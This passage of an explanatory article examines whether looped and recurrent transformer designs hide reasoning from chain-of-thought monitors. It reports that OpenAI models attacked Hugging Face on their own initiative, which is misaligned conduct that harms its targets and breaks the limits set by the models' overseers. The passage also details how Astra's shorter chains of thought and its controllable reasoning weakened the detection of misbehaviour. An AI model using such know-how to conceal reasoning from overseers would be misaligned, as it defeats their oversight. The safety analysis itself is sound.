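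The statement also doesn't settle whether, to improve performance, OpenAI deliberately limited how much of the model's reasoning people can see. TNW (2026) noted on 5 September that OpenAI hadn't confirmed reports that it did. Nor does the statement show what the architecture could do with more loops, since the limit applies only to the depth OpenAI uses now.

### Does looping hide reasoning?

Looping adds opaque serial depth, because the model computes for longer between one readable token and the next. Critics fear that the model will then write down less of what matters. In July, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that OpenAI's use of looping was "potentially reckless". *What’s neuralese and why is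 everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Raschka thinks that stronger models write shorter chains of thought because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, and that looping has little to do with it. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, but people don't take this as a sign that Sol's reasoning is hidden. Others point out that monitoring a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder in principle than monitoring an ordinary 64-layer model, since people can't read the layers of either.

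Astra's reasoning did become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that another model was substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought alone than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared, but on two kinds of test it remained even for long chains.

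Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. According to Semafor, Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chains were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16% and GPT-5.5 less than 2%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. If a task is too hard to do without writing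 out the steps, those steps still appear.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture didn't cause the increase in control. That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to work without writing, which extra depth would most directly improve. OpenAI found that this ability and control increased together. Pachocki offers another cause in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the release. He writes that better training on text makes models smarter even when they don't reason in words. He adds that models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning, and that their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, but he doesn't list looping as a cause.

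Whether a factor of two is small depends on how fast unwritten reasoning improves with depth. The blog post cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long, which would account for a good part of the increase in Astra. But the estimate is shaky, as the post says, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The comparison depends on Astra's depth relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, which isn't public.

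Z.ai's small model gives more direct evidence. The looped version wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens than the version without the loop, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai interprets this as reasoning that has moved from the text into the loop. Maier finds this plausible but notes that the extra training could also have shortened the answers. If Z.ai is right, looping does hide some reasoning, though two runs through the loop hide only a modest amount. The full-sized GLM-5.4, by contrast, tends to write very long chains of thought in which it keeps correcting itself.

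Proposed limits on hidden computation don't settle how much looping is too much, partly because people count the steps differently. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested that a model relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. He estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the limit would allow about 250 loops. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' finer count, one pass of Gemma 3 27B takes up to 11,662 steps, so nine loops would exceed the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reports that the circuit complexity experts he asked think a depth limit means little unless it is very low.

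Several critics worry more about future models than about Astra. Greenblatt asks whether OpenAI could raise the loop count with a little extra training. An ordinary model can't be deepened this way, because it needs new layers, which must then be trained. The results from InfiLoop and from Geiping and colleagues suggest that some looped models can. In other experiments, extra loops stopped helping soon after the count passed the number used in training. The largest open models use two loops, which doesn't suggest that their developers found many loops worthwhile.

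Competition could change that. Vegesna and Dahal found that greater depth reduced the compute needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 1.6 at a small scale, and they project a factor of 3.1 for the largest training runs. They regard writing out every step as an inferior substitute for depth. If their projection holds, companies will have a strong incentive to add more loops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, which would at least make such a change visible.

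### Depth that grows with the text

However many loops a looped transformer runs, it can carry results from its last layers at one token to its first layers at a later token only through the tokens it writes. Some new transformers remove this restriction by feeding a high-level state from each token into the computation for the next. This recurrence over time eliminates most of the training parallelism that looping preserves.

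Huang, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) study such a model in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*. They ask whether extra computation should go into more layers or more steps in time. To add steps, they insert a hidden "thought token" between every two tokens of text. It passes through the same layers as an ordinary token and refines the state, but produces no word. A 16-layer model with thought tokens runs 32 layers for every token of text, as many as a 32-layer model without them.

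The thought tokens recovered 67% of the improvement from doubling the depth of a 16-layer model and 81% for a 20-layer model, with about 48% fewer parameters than the deeper models. The remaining gaps were 0.006 and 0.004 bits per byte of text, which implies that doubling the layers improved predictions by only about 0.02 bits per byte.

The 16-layer model with thought tokens and the 32-layer model without them differ in parameters but have about the same serial depth. After 1,000 tokens of text, the longest path in each is about 32,000 layers. The experiment shows that reusing layers through thought tokens is almost as good as having twice as many layers, but it doesn't show that a path of 32,000 layers is useful.

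*Recurrent Looped Transformer* proposes a larger design, with 48 encoder layers that run in parallel over known text and 48 decoder layers that run token by token. The encoder and decoder share most of their weights. The decoder combines each encoded token with its own previous output and with stored attention data for recent tokens. The table compares this design with a 48-layer transformer after 10,000 tokens.

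| Design | Layers run per token | Longest path, in layers | Training over known text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 layers, run once | 48 | 48 | Parallel |
| 48 layers, looped twice | 96 | 96 | Parallel |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | 96 | about 480,000 | Encoder parallel, decoder token by token |

The last two designs do a similar amount of work per token, but the recurrent one has a path 5,000 times as long. As with the LSTM, the longer path helps only with information that arrived early, because the newest token still passes through at most 96 layers before the model responds to it.

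Yifan Zhang calls the depth "infinite" because the path can keep growing, but states that gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established". The eight-layer version's success at tracking swaps among five objects shows that the feedback can help a small network learn an update rule, but not that a large language model would gain enough to justify the slower training. Because the hidden path would grow with every token, the worry about unreadable reasoning applies far more to this design than to a model with two loops.

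### From puzzles to agents

None of the controlled experiments on looped language models tests an agent on a long task. InfiLoop and TRM revise a grid that they receive in full, and they can change a wrong digit in the next loop. An agent has to respond to new observations as it works, and it may not be able to undo an action such as deleting a file. Huang and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text. In Z.ai's comparison, the task most like an agent's is reasoning over long texts, where the looped version scored about seven points higher.

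In work by Ghugare et al. and Rusch et al., looped policies solved more grid puzzles and robot tasks than the same networks run once. But those tasks take only tens or hundreds of actions, and the agents are small networks trained for one kind of task rather than language models that write and use tools.

The large looped models work as agents, but their results don't isolate the effect of looping from other changes. Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra was also among the best models on an index of coding tasks for agents, but not far ahead. OpenAI also gave Astra new training, including extensive practice at operating computers, and hasn't published a comparison with an unlooped version. For GLM-5.4, Z.ai showed a complete game and a robot arm that the model had designed, but these are selected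 successes. In early coding tests by others, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competitor when both reasoned as much as they could.

One reason to expect more looped agents is that serial designs are at less of a disadvantage in reinforcement learning than in training on finished text. The blog post suggests that companies may be adopting these designs now because they spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

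A fair test of looping would train two copies of the same starting model with the same amount of compute, one with the loop and one without, and compare them on tasks that take a person many hours. Once Z.ai releases GLM-5.4's weights, others could also compare how it does on agent tasks when its middle layers run once instead of twice. That would exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model trained with two loops does badly when it stops after one.
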